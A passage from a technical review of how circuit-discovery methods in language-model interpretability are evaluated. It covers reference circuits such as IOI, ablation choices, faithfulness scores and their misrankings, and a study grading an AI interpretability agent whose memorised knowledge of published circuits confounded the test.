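The newest use of the hand-found circuits is to grade AI agents that do interpretability research. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, which appeared in March 2026, tested an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model from 2025. The researchers gave the agent 20 prompts and a list of the components in a published circuit, and asked it to work out what each component does. It proposed hypotheses, wrote new prompts to test them and ran standard tools such as activation patching, making about 14 tool calls per component. OpenAI's GPT-5 then compared the agent's explanations with the original researchers' and judged which ones matched.

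The test covered six published analyses, ranging from an 8-head circuit that predicts acronyms in GPT-2 small to a 64-head circuit in the much larger LLaMA-7B that tracks which object is in which box. The agent did fairly well, but a simpler system that was given a fixed set of experimental results and explained them in one go did about equally well. The agent could design experiments and revise its ideas, but the score didn't measure either ability.

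When the researchers looked more closely, they found errors in the answer key. Earlier researchers had labelled one head in the smaller language model Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the word just before the current one. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this. When the researchers checked 150 passages of ordinary text, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. The label came from a study of IOI, so it might fit IOI sentences better than ordinary text. But the agent had reasonable evidence for its answer, and the test would have marked it wrong. The researchers also found that several heads in the box-tracking circuit didn't consistently do what the original paper described. They concluded that their systems' explanations were in some cases more accurate than the published ones.

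Unlike a search algorithm such as ACDC, a language model may have read the paper that contains the answers. When the researchers asked Claude about the IOI circuit without letting it run any experiments, it listed the heads by layer and number and described their roles. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of knowing the circuit. Claude's prior knowledge would have been easy to miss, because Claude didn't mention recognising the task during the analysis, its explanations mostly avoided the paper's vocabulary, and its answers weren't perfect.

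To find out how much Claude relied on memory, the researchers mixed its experimental results with shuffled ones. Accuracy hardly changed until the shuffled share passed 70%, then fell sharply. If Claude had only been reciting the paper, it would have scored just as well on fully shuffled results, so it must have used the evidence to some extent. The steady accuracy below 70% is harder to interpret, because Claude may have relied on memory or may have detected the pattern despite the noise.

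The researchers also tried a test that needs no published explanation. They swapped the weights of two heads and measured how much the model's output changed. If two heads do the same job, swapping them should make little difference. They then scored each way of grouping the heads from −1 to 1, where a high score means that the heads in a group are more interchangeable with each other than with the rest. The published groupings scored higher than random ones on all five tasks they tested, with 0.21 against −0.28 on IOI. These results independently support the published groupings, although the published grouping scored only 0.02 on one task, and on acronyms it scored 0.16 against 0.30 for the agent's best grouping.

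### Why researchers keep copying

Authors state several of their reasons for reusing earlier tests. Bian and colleagues chose familiar tasks to compare their method fairly with earlier ones. Hsu and colleagues restricted their circuits to attention heads for the same reason, even though CD-T can handle other components. They add that researchers use the circuits found by hand because no true circuits are available.

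Ready-made data also encourages researchers to reuse IOI. Many search methods need pairs of prompts, one normal and one altered, that match token for token, and these already exist for IOI. Seth and colleagues write that the difficulty of making new ones "has kept circuit discovery largely confined to the canonical task set". Their library automates that work, so they have an interest in stressing the difficulty, but other papers support their claim. Zheng and colleagues, for example, built their IOI sentences from the names, places and objects that Wang and colleagues had used.

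Slow methods can finish on small models. Syed and colleagues ran exact activation patching only on Docstring's four-layer model, because GPT-2 small would have required too much compute. Hsu and colleagues dropped ACDC from one comparison because it would have taken hours. When Zheng and colleagues moved to a model with 1.7 billion parameters and a limit of 48 hours, activation patching, their strongest competitor, completed one run instead of three. A researcher who chooses a larger model may lose baselines that readers want to see.

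Seth and colleagues complain that each method comes in its own repository with its own file format, so combining them takes a lot of work. That should discourage copying, but it also makes a task that already runs in most of these repositories more attractive than a new one, though this second effect is an inference.

Reviewers may also encourage copying by asking for results on IOI or a comparison with ACDC, and authors may include these in advance to avoid the request. None of these papers mentions such a request, but published reviews or a survey of authors could show whether this happens.

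### Copying as a coordination problem

These reasons can keep a weak test in use even if every author knows a better one. Suppose an author's payoff from a test is its validity plus 4 times the share of peers who use the same test. The old test has a validity of 1 and the new one has a validity of 3. If a share $p$ of peers uses the new test, the payoffs are

$$\text{old} = 1 + 4(1-p), \qquad \text{new} = 3 + 4p$$

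When 10% of peers use the new test, the old one gives an author 1 + 3.6 = 4.6 and the new one gives 3 + 0.4 = 3.4, so a sensible author stays with the old test. The payoffs are equal at $p = 0.25$. Above that share, the new test has the higher payoff, and each author who switches widens the gap. Each author gets 5 if everyone uses the old test and 7 if everyone uses the new one, so all of them would gain by switching together. But the first to switch alone drops from 5 to 3.

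If $c$ is the weight authors place on sharing a test with peers and $d$ is the new test's advantage in validity, the tipping point is $(c-d)/2c$, or 25% when $c = 4$ and $d = 2$. If $c$ were below 2 with the same $d$, authors would adopt the new test even if nobody used it at the start.

The example assumes that authors choose one test. An author who runs both gets the validity of the new test and comparability with everyone, for a payoff of 3 + 4 = 7 minus a penalty for the extra work. When 10% of peers use the new test, running both beats running only the old test as long as that penalty is less than 2.4. Hsu and colleagues, Bian and colleagues, and Zheng and colleagues did something like this, reporting recovery of the published circuit alongside a measure that doesn't depend on it.

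Economists call the general phenomenon path dependence, meaning that the outcome depends on the order of early events as well as on the merits of the options. Paul David made the idea famous in 1985 with the example of the QWERTY keyboard. Typists learned QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew the layout.

W. Brian Arthur gave the idea a mathematical form in 1989. In his model, people choose one at a time between two technologies, and each technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. Some people prefer A and others prefer B. Suppose those who prefer B value it 2 points more than A, and each earlier adopter adds 0.1 to a technology's value. Once A is more than 20 adopters ahead, they choose A too, so its lead can only grow. Which technology gains such a lead may depend on who happened to choose early.

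The history of the IOI test resembles this model in some ways. Wang and colleagues happened to study IOI in GPT-2 small, and when Conmy and colleagues needed finished circuits to test ACDC, few others existed. Each later paper that used the task made it more useful for comparison.

But a standard can last without being worse than its rivals. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis made this objection to the QWERTY story in 1990, arguing that the evidence for the rival Dvorak layout was weak. The objection also applies to circuit discovery. To show lock-in, a critic needs a better test that researchers know about but don't use, and the obvious candidate, faithfulness, has its own problems.

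Recent work suggests that researchers can drop the answer key more easily than the tasks. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits that stay the same when a few prompts are added, removed or replaced. They judged the circuits by accuracy and size, not by overlap with the published ones. For language, though, they still used GPT-2 small with IOI, a harder version of IOI, and Greater-Than. Dropping the answer key only meant reporting a different number, whereas a new task would have required new prompts and baseline runs.

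## What the reference comparison measures when ablations differ

Miller and colleagues argue that a task has no single correct circuit, because the correct circuit depends on the ablation. An edge can be essential when researchers replace its signal with zeros but useless when they replace it with the signal from another prompt. Researchers who score a search method by how much of a published circuit it recovers assume that the task has only one correct circuit. The method may therefore score lower for finding a circuit that is correct for its own ablation but not for the one used to define the published circuit.

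### Six choices in every ablation

Miller and colleagues describe an ablation in terms of six choices. The table lists the options for each choice and the ones used in the IOI and ACDC studies. The IOI study supplied the best-known reference circuit, and the ACDC study scored methods against it.

| Choice | Options | IOI study | ACDC study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granularity | Layers, heads and MLPs, single neurons, sparse features | Heads | Heads and MLPs |
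| Component | Node, edge or whole path | Nodes for testing, paths for discovery | Edges |
| Value | Zeros, noise, mean, resample | Mean | Resample |
| Token positions | All, or only specific ones | Specific | All |
| Direction | Damage a normal run, or repair an altered one | Damage | Damage |
| Set | The circuit, or everything outside it | Outside | Outside |

The two studies agree only on direction and set. None of the seven studies that Miller and colleagues tabulated matches another on all six attributes, although some come close. The Greater-Than study differs from ACDC only in ablating paths instead of edges.

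A node is a whole component, such as an attention head. Ablating it changes what every later component receives from it, whereas ablating an edge changes what just one of them receives. A path is a chain of edges from input to output. Path ablation is the most precise of the three, but the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so it often takes too much compute.

The replacement value determines what information survives ablation. Zero ablation removes all of it, whereas mean and resample ablation remove only what varies between prompts and so keep the model closer to normal. For noise ablation, researchers add random numbers to the input token embeddings and use the resulting activations. Like zeros, noise can push the model into states it never reaches in normal use.

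Token positions matter because a head may have its effect at only one position in the sentence, such as the second "John". Most search methods assume that a circuit is the same at every position, which Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) criticise in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*.

Direction and set together determine what a good circuit should do:

- If researchers ablate everything outside the circuit, the model should still do the task.
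- If they ablate the circuit itself, the model should fail.
- If they run an altered prompt and restore the circuit's normal signals, the model should succeed again.
- If they restore everything except the circuit, the model should go on failing.

A component can pass one of these tests and fail another. If either of two heads is enough to produce the answer, ablating one changes nothing, but restoring either one in an altered run brings the answer back. If the model needs both heads, ablating either destroys the answer, and restoring only one doesn't bring it back. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* treats the first case as an OR gate and the second as an AND gate, and combines ablation with restoration to tell them apart.

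### Remeasuring the IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of heads and the connections between them, but they tested it by ablating whole heads. This leaves every connection between circuit heads in place, including those outside the circuit. Miller and colleagues instead ablated the connections (edges), at the token positions Wang and colleagues had specified. The median faithfulness rose from around the published 87% to well over 100%, so the isolated circuit usually favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. Miller and colleagues call this concerning because the edge-level test best represents what Wang and colleagues had claimed.

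Other changes also affected the score. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, although the difference was statistically significant for heads but not for edges. Ablating at every token position instead of specific ones also lowered the score. Faithfulness was higher for sentences in which the repeated name comes first, as in "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". Faithfulness also rose steadily as the researchers computed the mean over more altered prompts. Wang and colleagues had used about seven for each sentence template.

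The order of two arithmetic steps matters as well. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts and then took the percentage. Miller and colleagues also took the percentage for each prompt and then averaged the percentages, which gave substantially higher scores. Two invented prompts show how this happens:

| | Full model | Circuit | Percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4 | 3 | 75% |
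| Prompt 2 | 1 | 2 | 200% |
| Average | 2.5 | 2.5 | 137.5% |

Averaging first gives 2.5/2.5, or 100%. Averaging the percentages gives 137.5%.

The higher figure isn't necessarily the better one. If the full model barely prefers the right name on some prompt, with a logit difference of 0.01, a circuit with a difference of 1 scores 10,000% on that prompt, and that score can dominate the average. Miller and colleagues found scores in the tens of thousands of percent. Averaging before dividing is less sensitive to such prompts, so Wang and colleagues' formula is defensible.

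But a single average hides how much scores vary between prompts. If the full model's logit difference were the same on every prompt, a circuit that scored 0% on half of them and 200% on the rest would average 100%. The IOI circuit's scores are less extreme but still vary widely, even without the outliers. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit is faithful on average but not on many individual prompts, and they recommend reporting the worst case along with the average.

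They found similar problems in two other circuits. Heimersheim and Janiak had tested the Docstring circuit by resampling whole heads. With edge ablations, the circuit does much better under mean ablation than under resampling, so they might have trusted it more or less depending on a choice they had little reason to think about.

The other case, a circuit that Nanda and colleagues had studied in Pythia-2.8B, shows why mean and resample ablation can disagree. The model has to recall whether a famous athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. Mean-ablating the entire model reduces its accuracy to chance, about 33%. Resampling reduces it to 0%, because the altered prompt always names an athlete from a different sport, so the replacement signals carry a specific wrong answer. The circuit also scores 0% under resampling. Nanda and colleagues were looking for where the model recalls the fact,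 not for a complete circuit, so this result doesn't refute their work.

All of these results concern the score of a single circuit. They show that a faithfulness score means little unless we know how it was computed, but they don't show that any search method should have been ranked differently.

### A compiled model with two correct circuits

Miller and colleagues used the two compiled Tracr models from the ACDC study, whose algorithms are known, to examine how ablation relates to the ranking of methods.

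X-Proportion is a transformer that outputs, at each position, the fraction of characters so far that are "x". For the input y, x, z, x, w, the correct outputs are 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and 2/5. The first MLP layer marks which characters are "x". One attention head in the next layer receives these marks along an edge from the MLP layer and averages them over all positions up to the current one. Another edge, directly from the input, carries the position information the head needs to average over the first four characters when it is at the fourth.

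Whether the edge from the input belongs to the circuit depends on the ablation:

1. Under resample ablation, researchers replace the edge's signal with the one from an altered input such as z, w, w, y, x. The fourth character is now "y" instead of "x", but it is still the fourth. The head uses only the positional information on this edge, so the output stays the same and the edge is not part of the circuit.
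2. Under zero ablation, the positional information disappears too. The head can no longer tell which characters to average, so the output goes wrong and the edge is part of the circuit.

Conmy and colleagues included this edge in their answer key, and it belongs there under zero ablation. But in their main comparison, they ran ACDC and the methods compared with it using resample ablation or an approximation to it, so the answer key contained a different circuit from the one these methods were meant to find.

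Miller and colleagues removed the mismatch by using the circuit that is correct under resampling as the key. They also changed subnetwork probing and head importance scoring to score individual edges. All three methods then recovered the circuit perfectly.

The same thing happened on the other compiled model, which reverses a list, but the two keys differ far more there. AutoCircuit's *Reverse official*, a documentation page for the software that Miller and colleagues released, lists ten edges for zero ablation and only two for resampling. To reverse a list of fixed length, a head has to attend to the right position and copy the element there. The attention pattern depends only on position, so resampling doesn't change it. The two remaining edges carry the copied element from the input to the head and from the head to the output.

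These numbers may explain ACDC's AUC of 0.200 on list reversal, which is far worse than random ranking. Conmy and colleagues drew the ROC curve pessimistically, counting a correct edge that a method never selects as found only after every wrong edge has been included. A search that found only the two edges that matter under resampling would have an AUC of 2/10, or 0.2. Conmy and colleagues count 15 edges in the same key, probably because they include connections inside heads. On that count, finding only three correct edges would also give 0.2. If this is what happened, ACDC found the complete circuit for its own ablation and still got the lowest score of the three methods.

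Conmy and colleagues had noticed the problem with positions. They write in an appendix that they randomised the positional information in the altered inputs, because otherwise the search misses components that depend only on position. This should have removed the mismatch, and Miller and colleagues don't discuss the randomisation. The AUC of 0.200 suggests that the runs behind the main comparison didn't include it, but the ACDC paper doesn't make this clear.

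### How a different key reverses a ranking

A small example shows how a single disputed edge can change which method wins. Suppose a model has ten edges, a to j, and two methods rank them from most to least important:

- Method A: a, b, d, c, e, f, g, h, i, j
- Method B: a, c, b, d, e, f, g, h, i, j

Edge c carries only positional information, so the key for zero ablation, {a, b, c}, includes it, but the key for resampling, {a, b}, does not. As before, the AUC is the share of pairs in which an edge from the key ranks above an edge outside it.

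With the key {a, b, c}, there are 3 × 7 = 21 pairs. Method A gets one of them wrong, because it ranks d above c, so its AUC is 20/21, or 0.95. Method B gets all 21 right and scores 1.00.

With the key {a, b}, there are 2 × 8 = 16 pairs. Method A gets all of them right and scores 1.00. Method B ranks c above b, so its AUC is 15/16, or 0.94.

B scores higher with one key and A with the other, even though the model and each method's ranking of the edges stay the same.

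The list-reversal results include an actual reversal of this sort, although the researchers first changed the ablation used in the search while keeping the key fixed.

| Ablation in the search | Answer key | ACDC | Subnetwork probing | Head importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resample | Zero ablation | 0.200 | 0.416 | 0.656 |
| Zero | Zero ablation | 1.000 | 0.692 | 0.656 |
| Resample, all methods scoring edges | Resample ablation | Perfect | Perfect | Perfect |

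In the first row, Conmy and colleagues searched with resampling but scored the results against the key for zero ablation, and ACDC came last of the three methods. When they searched with zeros, which matched the key, the ranking reversed. In the last row, from Miller and colleagues, the search also matches the key, and the methods tie. The mismatch therefore changed a ranking, but only on a tiny model whose task shows no difference between the methods once the test is fair.

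The hand-found circuits may have the opposite mismatch. Wang and colleagues used signals from altered prompts both to find and to test the IOI circuit, so their circuit explains what varies between IOI sentences. Conmy and colleagues took ACDC's poor results with zeros on this circuit as evidence against zero ablation. But the results may also be poor because a search with zeros looks for extra components that the reference circuit was never meant to contain. Their other evidence against zero ablation, from the reset networks, doesn't depend on the reference circuit.

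### Nodes converted into edges

The methods in the ACDC comparison also differed in the components they select. ACDC selects edges individually, whereas subnetwork probing and head importance scoring originally selected nodes. Conmy and colleagues converted the node results to edges by including every edge between two selected nodes.

Miller and colleagues point out that a node-based method may then be unable to rank the edges correctly. Suppose heads P and Q both read the input and write to the output, but Q, which comes later, doesn't use what P produces. The correct circuit contains both heads but not the edge from P to Q. ACDC can drop this edge, but a node-based method that correctly selects P and Q has to include it and loses points as a result.

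Conmy and colleagues knew this was unfair to the other two methods, so they also scored all three on nodes. The averages below cover the three circuits found by hand and the two compiled models, and use resample ablation.

| What the test scores | ACDC | Subnetwork probing | Head importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edges | 0.596 | 0.692 | 0.407 |
| Nodes | 0.639 | 0.773 | 0.512 |

The rivals gained more than ACDC did, so the conversion had probably held them back. But that doesn't explain the overall ranking, because the average order stayed the same. On IOI, the change worked against subnetwork probing, which led ACDC by 0.888 to 0.868 on edges but trailed it by 0.852 to 0.873 on nodes.

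Converting a reference circuit from nodes to edges can also change what a comparison measures. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) needed edge-level versions of circuits from InterpBench, a collection of models trained to contain prescribed circuits, for *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*. InterpBench's own test keeps whole nodes, including everything they send to later components. Keeping only the edges listed in the published graph can cut some of these signals and change what the circuit computes, so they kept every outgoing connection of each node. In one task, this increased the number of edges from 30 to 587. Scoring a method against the 30 edges would be a very different test from scoring it against the 587, although both sets describe the same nodes.

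### Why the IOI reference has two sizes

The size of the IOI reference differs between papers. Conmy and colleagues count 1,041 edges, whereas Geng and colleagues count 963. Neither paper explains the gap, but judging by the arithmetic, they probably counted edges differently.

An attention head compares queries with keys to determine which positions to attend to, then copies information from the values at those positions. Conmy and colleagues treat these three inputs as separate points in the graph. They seem to count the links from each head's query, key and value to its own output as three edges, which other researchers leave out. The circuit has 26 heads, so these links would add 26 × 3 = 78 edges, which is exactly the difference between 1,041 and 963.

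The edge counts for the whole model fit the same explanation. *Mechanistic Unveiling of Transformer Circuits* (2025) counts 158 nodes in GPT-2 small (the input, 144 heads, 12 MLP layers and the output) and 32,491 edges. Counting every possible connection between components gives the same number:

$$\sum_{\ell=0}^{11} 36\,(1+13\ell) \;+\; \sum_{\ell=0}^{11} (13+13\ell) \;+\; 157 \;=\; 32{,}491$$

Here $\ell$ is the layer, starting from 0. Before layer $\ell$ there are $1+13\ell$ components, namely the input, plus 12 heads and one MLP for each earlier layer. Each of the layer's 36 head inputs (three for each of 12 heads) can read from all of them. The layer's MLP can read from the same components and from the layer's 12 heads, and the output can read from all 157 other nodes. These connections total 32,491. Adding three internal links for each of the 144 heads gives 32,491 + 432 = 32,923, the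 total in the ACDC paper.

Miller and colleagues confirm that their software, AutoCircuit, counts edges differently from ACDC and leaves out what ACDC calls "direct computation" edges. They and *How To Do Patching Fast*, a post that introduced AutoCircuit, both say the underlying graphs are equivalent. Geng and colleagues' other references are also smaller than ACDC's. Greater-Than has 235 edges instead of 262, a gap that nine heads would explain at three edges each. Docstring has 24 instead of 37. That gap of 13 isn't a multiple of three, but it could arise if the Docstring reference leaves out some inputs of some heads.

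The difference in edge count should barely change a method's AUC, because the reference makes up about 3% of the model's edges either way. Raw counts of recovered edges are less safe to compare, since 500 edges would be 48% of one reference and 52% of the other.

The choice of edges for the reference matters more. Wang and colleagues treated MLP layers as part of the direct route between two heads, so the edge-level version of their circuit contains many MLP connections. According to *Ioi official*, another page of AutoCircuit's documentation, "most of them are probably not important", so the library offers a rough alternative reference that keeps only the first MLP layer. A method that ignores unimportant MLP edges would lose points against the full reference but not against the shorter one, as in the example with edge c.

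### Different ablations as different questions

Miller and colleagues think researchers who choose different ablations are asking different questions, each of which can be legitimate. With zero ablation, the IOI circuit has to include the components that make the model output a name at all. With mean ablation over similar sentences, those components keep working outside the circuit, so the circuit only has to pick the right name. On this view, a reference circuit is still useful as long as the search uses the same ablation as the reference and the paper states which question they answer.

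Others think some ablations are simply better than others. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) replace a component's signal with the constant that harms the model's performance least, and argue that this measures the component's importance better than earlier methods do. Their argument is compatible with the view of Miller and colleagues. A constant can't carry anything specific to one prompt, so optimal ablation still measures the importance of information that varies between prompts. It may be the best way to do that without being the right way to find out what makes the model output a name.

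Stating the question also leaves part of the IOI problem unsolved. A researcher who averages over seven altered prompts instead of a hundred is asking the same question but gets a noisier estimate. Miller and colleagues hold that some of the six choices have a right answer. They say that researchers who specify a circuit as edges should test it by ablating edges, and that if they specify token positions, they should ablate at those positions too.

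Several papers from 2026 do state which ablation they use, and some check whether their results depend on it. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zero ablation, acknowledges that zero is an arbitrary value, and repeats the main experiments with mean ablation. *Circuit Condensation* (2026), which describes a way to train a model so that a smaller circuit carries out a behaviour, uses resample ablation for every circuit it compares. Under mean ablation, the accuracy of one of its Docstring circuits in Llama-3.2-3B falls to zero, while a circuit of the same size in the smaller Llama-3.2-1B still reaches 92%. The paper therefore doesn't claim that its circuits work when everything else is set to zero.

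Such a check can also overturn a finding about the model. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), circuits extracted from one group of inputs worked slightly better on that group than other circuits, which might suggest that the model has specialised mechanisms for different inputs. The advantage was statistically significant in every model under resample ablation and in none under mean ablation. Under zero ablation it vanished, and in two models it reversed. The paper concludes that the advantage came from the resampled signals rather than real specialisation. The mean-ablation result is weaker evidence for the larger models, because in those models the shared core of the circuits had almost stopped working.

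In course notes written with Prakash, Atkinson judges that the idea of checking search methods against known circuits "has held up reasonably well". The compiled models partly support this, since every method finds the right circuit once the key matches. But a test can't rank methods that all get a perfect score, so researchers need harder models, for which a matching key is difficult to obtain. For example, to get a zero-ablation key for IOI, researchers would have to do a new investigation by hand, which would have its own omissions and arbitrary choices. By contrast, they can compute a faithfulness score under any ablation without a key.

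## Faithfulness scores as the replacement, and their own errors

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) argued that researchers should compare circuits by faithfulness rather than by overlap with a reference circuit, and showed that overlap can be badly misleading. It didn't show that the circuit with the higher faithfulness score is the better one, and later studies found many pairs for which it isn't.

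### How a circuit can overlap heavily and still fail

The argument against overlap came with a new search method. EAP estimates an edge's importance from the gradient on the normal prompt, and this goes wrong if that gradient is zero. Suppose the logit difference stays flat while an edge's signal is below 3, then rises by 1 for every unit above 3. The signal is 2 on the normal prompt and 5 on the altered one, so replacing the normal value with the altered one raises the logit difference by 2. But the gradient at 2 is zero, so EAP estimates no effect and ranks the edge last.

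EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts:

$$\Delta L \approx (e_{\text{altered}} - e_{\text{normal}})^{\top}\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\left.\frac{\partial L}{\partial e}\right|_{x_k}, \qquad x_k = x_{\text{altered}} + \frac{k}{m}\,(x_{\text{normal}} - x_{\text{altered}})$$

Here $x$ is the list of numbers that encodes the input tokens, and $m$ is usually 5. If the signal in the example moves evenly from 5 to 2, the five points are 4.4, 3.8, 3.2, 2.6 and 2. The gradient is 1 at the first three points and 0 at the last two, so it averages 0.6. The estimate is then 3 × 0.6 = 1.8, close to the true value of 2. Averaging also lets researchers use KL divergence as the metric, which they can't do with plain EAP.

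In experiments on six tasks, EAP's circuits were less faithful than EAP-IG's, although both methods' circuits shared most of their nodes with circuits from earlier work. One EAP circuit contained 90% of the nodes in the IOI circuit but had 0% faithfulness. The corresponding figure for Greater-Than was 51%. This can happen because components depend on one another. If a signal has to pass through ten components in a row, a circuit with nine of them has 90% overlap but doesn't work.

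Overlap also can't show whether two circuits transfer to each other's tasks equally well. For one pair of circuits, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov measured a node overlap of 0.58, but faithfulness was 0.61 when they tested one circuit on the other's task and only 0.2 the other way round.

Faithfulness scores still involved an inherited choice of ablation method. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov used resample ablation and wrote that they expected mean ablation to give similar results, but they did not check. Later results from Miller and colleagues count against that expectation. However, scores that change with the ablation method could still rank circuits correctly.

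### Testing whether the higher score marks the better circuit

In October 2026, Geng and colleagues tested the order directly. They compared circuits of exactly the same size, because a larger circuit may do better just by containing more of the model. They measured each circuit in two ways:

- Validation faithfulness, $F$, is the average KL divergence between the circuit's output and the model's on 100 prompts, with a minus sign so that higher is better. The researchers computed it under resample, mean and zero ablation.
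- Held-out agreement, $Q$, is how often the circuit gives the same answer as the model on 100 other prompts, mistakes included. The researchers always computed it under resample ablation, with three altered prompts for each normal one. For Greater-Than they counted any valid later year as correct.

Call the circuit with the higher $Q$ the better one, $B$, and the other the worse one, $W$. The faithfulness score misranks the pair if

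$$Q(B) > Q(W) \quad\text{but}\quad F(W) > F(B)$$

Some of the circuits came from swapping some components of a known circuit for the same number from outside it. No search method was involved, so any misranking of these circuits had to come from the evaluation. The others came from running EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and an edge version of subnetwork probing (Edge-SP) 30 times each per task. The table gives the share of misranked pairs and, in brackets, the average loss in $Q$ from choosing the worse circuit, in percentage points. The rows for search methods pool IOI, Greater-Than, Docstring and acronyms.

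| Source of the circuits | Resample ablation | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited, IOI | 6.1% (2.8) | 24.7% (6.3) | 19.5% (15.0) |
| Edited, Greater-Than | 4.4% (1.2) | 6.2% (1.1) | 53.4% (25.5) |
| Edited, Docstring | 5.6% (1.5) | 12.7% (3.6) | 18.6% (5.5) |
| Edited, acronyms | 7.8% (4.0) | 20.2% (15.7) | 33.8% (25.5) |
| Found by EAP | 15.9% (1.8) | 23.1% (2.6) | 44.1% (4.1) |
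| Found by EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1) | 46.2% (1.5) | 37.6% (1.4) |
| Found by ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 25.2% (1.3) | 39.9% (1.4) |
| Found by Edge-SP | 13.2% (2.0) | 18.8% (4.3) | 42.9% (11.8) |

Under resample ablation, the score misranks between 13.2% and 24.4% of the pairs that a search method produces, compared with about half for a coin toss. Most of these errors are small. The median loss is 0.67 points, or two answers out of 300 on a task with one answer per prompt, and only 36 of the 959 misranked pairs lose 5 points or more. Geng and colleagues set no minimum gap for these rates, and with so few prompts, many of the smallest reversals could be due to chance. EAP-IG may have the highest rate simply because its circuits are hard to tell apart, since on IOI they agree with the model 98% of the time on average.

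The two measures can also disagree for good reason. Suppose the model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.55 and "John" 0.45. One circuit gives them 0.95 and 0.05, and another gives them 0.48 and 0.52. The first circuit agrees with the model's answer, but its KL divergence is 0.69. The second gives a different answer from the model, with a divergence of only 0.01. The first circuit scores better on $Q$ and the second on $F$, and it isn't obvious that $Q$ ranks them correctly.

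### The held-out test uses resampling too

On Greater-Than, replacing resample ablation with zero ablation raises the misranking rate from 4.4% to 53.4%, slightly worse than chance, and the losses are large. But $Q$ comes from resample ablation, so only the 4.4% compares measurements made with the same kind of ablation. The 53.4% shows that a circuit's score under zero ablation barely predicts how the circuit will behave under resampling. If Geng and colleagues had measured $Q$ with zero ablation, the resampling scores might have looked just as bad.

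Anyone who shares Miller and colleagues' view that different ablations test different things could defend this as a mismatch of questions. That defence only works for researchers who state their question and don't present the higher-scoring circuit as better in general. It also doesn't account for the misrankings under resampling.

Zero ablation isn't always the least reliable choice. On IOI, the KL divergence score ranks an edited circuit above the published one in 33.9% of cases under mean ablation and 3.9% under zero ablation. With logit difference, zero ablation misranks 79% of the pairs of edited IOI circuits, so picking the circuit with the lower score would be right more often. One likely reason is that Geng and colleagues' version of this score is highest for the largest logit difference instead of the one closest to the model's.

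The researchers repeated the experiment on ten models from InterpBench, which contain circuits known in advance. In one model, 129 of 180 edited circuits scored higher than the known circuit under zero ablation, although on average they reproduced the model's answers 61 percentage points less often than the known circuit did. Under resampling, only two edited circuits scored higher, and they reproduced the model's answers almost as often as the known circuit.

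### Restoring signals from the intact model

Geng and colleagues blame the misrankings on what they call context distortion. Components inside the circuit still receive some of the replaced signals as inputs, so they compute under conditions that may never arise in normal use. A circuit can score well because the replacements happen to disrupt it little, even if another circuit of the same size matches the model better.

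To test this explanation, they chose 100 pairs that were misranked on both sets of prompts and had a gap in $Q$ of at least half a point. They left the circuits unchanged but restored some of the replaced signals to what the intact model produces on the same prompt. They tried ten random selections at each of five sizes, from 80% of the eligible groups of connections down to 5%. In 96 of the 100 pairs, at least one selection reversed the ranking on both the validation and held-out prompts. In 60 pairs, a 5% selection was enough, and the typical repair at that size restored 17 connections into a single component.

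This is good evidence that the replaced signals affect the ranking, but weaker evidence that they distort it, because each pair got up to 50 attempts and the study had no matched random controls. Two circuits with nearly equal scores might swap ranks after almost any disturbance. A useful control would run the same search on pairs that the score had ranked correctly. If the search also reversed most of those, the 96 reversals would show mainly that the rankings are fragile.

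The repair can't serve as a new score either. Geng and colleagues point out that the restored signals may carry information the circuit couldn't compute on its own. They also accept that $Q$ tests behaviour and can't identify the mechanism.

### Good averages and bad worst cases

Both $F$ and $Q$ are averages, which can hide failures on individual prompts. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the worst failures of three published circuits. For each circuit, they paired each of 1,000 normal prompts with each of 1,000 altered ones and measured the KL divergence between circuit and model on all million pairs. They also ran a milder version that matched prompts as in the original datasets, so that in IOI, for example, only the names differed.

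| Circuit | Mean divergence, any altered prompt | Worst case, any altered prompt | Mean divergence, matched prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 14.64 | 0.59 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 12.07 | 1.38 |
| Greater-Than | 2.09 | 5.31 | 0.08 |

The worst IOI case was the sentence "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to". The model continued with "Tiffany", but the circuit's top answer was "them" when the replacement signals came from a prompt about a garden and a drink. For Docstring, seven of the ten worst cases shared one altered prompt, whose function has a parameter called "file", and the circuit tended to predict "file" even when the normal prompt didn't contain it. The Greater-Than circuit did much better. Its top answer matched the model's even in its ten worst cases.

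Mixing places and objects freely is a harsh test, and most of the average divergence on IOI disappears when they match. The test is still fair because, as the researchers argue, nothing in Wang and colleagues' explanation depends on the place or the object, so changing them shouldn't matter. Even with matched prompts, the worst IOI pair has a divergence of nearly 9, about 15 standard deviations above the mean.

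Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that romantic objects activate parts of the model outside the IOI circuit. Their list of the ten worst cases only weakly supports this. Six involve a kiss or a necklace, but four of those six use the same sentence, and the other four cases involve a basketball. They offer further evidence in an appendix.

Reporting bad cases needn't take much computing. According to one study's calculation, with about 1,050 independent samples, the sample's 99.5th percentile has a 95% chance of being at least as high as the true 99th percentile. But the study tested only one circuit per task, so its results help readers judge how far to trust each circuit, not whether a rival would have done better.

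### Why completeness and minimality don't fill the gap

Wang and colleagues tested completeness and minimality as well as faithfulness. They tested completeness by removing the same components from the circuit and the model. Minimality requires every component in the circuit to matter. In a LessWrong post, Niels and Iván showed that the formal versions of these criteria can give strange results.

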